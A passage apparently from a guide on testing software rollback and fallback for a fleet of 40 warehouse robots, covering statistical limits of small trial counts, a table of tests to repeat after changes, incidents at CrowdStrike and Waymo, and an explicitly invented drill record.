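The formula also assumes that trials are alike and independent. Lonkar warns against treating related test cases as independent, and 300 switches on one bench arm are closely related. They provide little evidence about a robot whose disk is nearly full. The 480 fallback trials are not alike, because they cover eight different cases. Each case has only 60 trials, so the limit for dropping a box is 4.9%, not the 0.6% suggested by the pooled total. After ten power cuts at one moment, the failure rate at that moment could still be as high as 26%, which is a reason to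 automate the cuts and run many more.

CrowdStrike's history shows how little a short run of successes proves. Four earlier configuration files of the same type had worked as expected before the one that caused the crash. Even if all five had been alike, four successes would not have ruled out a failure rate as high as 53%, at 95% confidence, and the fifth file differed in what it made the program read.

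Exercises with people will never reach these numbers. At two a year, ten exercises take five years, and many of the staff will have left by then. The operator learns more by timing the exercises than by counting how many pass.

### When to repeat a test

Each update changes which version the robots would go back to. When version 16 arrives, the rollback version may become version 15, which the operator has never restored. The operator therefore needs to repeat the bench test for every release.

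| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New release | Bench; one robot |
| New gripper, camera or computer | Bench; one robot; model off |
| New format for maps or item records | Bench; one robot; cuts during conversion |
| New bootloader or firmware | Bench; all power cuts |
| New fleet server or network | Network cuts; model off; part of the fleet |
| New shelves or aisles | One robot; model off |
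| New safety lead, deputy or supplier contact | Unannounced exercise |
| Six months without a test | All of them |

Tests that involve no person or moving arm are easy to repeat once they are automated. *Power-failure during update* shows that the developers of the bootloader wolfBoot run simulated updates, including one that ends in a return to the old version, whenever somebody changes the main code or proposes a change. A robot supplier could do the same with the bench computer.

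A new incident should also prompt further testing. Waymo began returning passengers to freeways in July 2026, after correcting the software that had let its cars into construction zones. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones, and Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo attributed the new closed-lane recall to unusual circumstances, which may differ from those in spring, and was still working on the remedy. If a robot fails in an unusual way after a successful return to service, the warehouse should add that failure to its list of test cases, and the restored version has to pass it too.

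### A drill record for the 40 robots

The record below is invented. It lists the failures next to the passes so the next safety lead can see what the team corrected.

```
drill:            2 to 17 November, picking
reason:           new gripper G3 on 12 robots; new deputy
versions:         picking-15 in use; picking-14 restored
led by:           safety lead

1 bench           60 switches, 0 failures
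                  still possible: failure rate up to 4.9%
  result:         pass

2 one robot       robot 8, current map and item records
                  430 picks, 19 failed (limit 30)
                  September speed limit kept
  result:         pass

3 cuts            60 power, 30 network
                  item records unreadable after 1 power cut
  result:         fail
  correction:     convert a copy, keep the original
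  repeated:       12 November, all 90 cuts, 0 failures
  result:         pass

4 model off       8 cases, 60 trials each
                  0 boxes dropped, 0 contacts with dummy
                  longest normal stop 1.5 m (limit 1.6 m)
  result:         pass

5 part of fleet   robots 2, 8, 15, 22, 29, 36
                  all back in 14 minutes (limit 15)
                  430 picks, 23 failed (limit 30)
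                  robot 40, gripper G3: picking-14 rejected
  result:         pass

6 people          17 November, 19:40, unannounced
  notice:         1 minute   (limit 2)
  reach:          16 minutes (limit 10)
  decide:         9 minutes  (limit 15)
  act:            3 minutes  (limit 5)
  decision:       clean lenses, keep picking-15; correct
  restart test:   supervisor's command rejected; correct
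  result:         fail; old phone number for new deputy

to do:            correct the number; repeat test 6 by
                  15 December, date known to organiser only
next full drill:  by 17 May, or after a listed change
signed:           safety lead, manufacturer, model supplier
```
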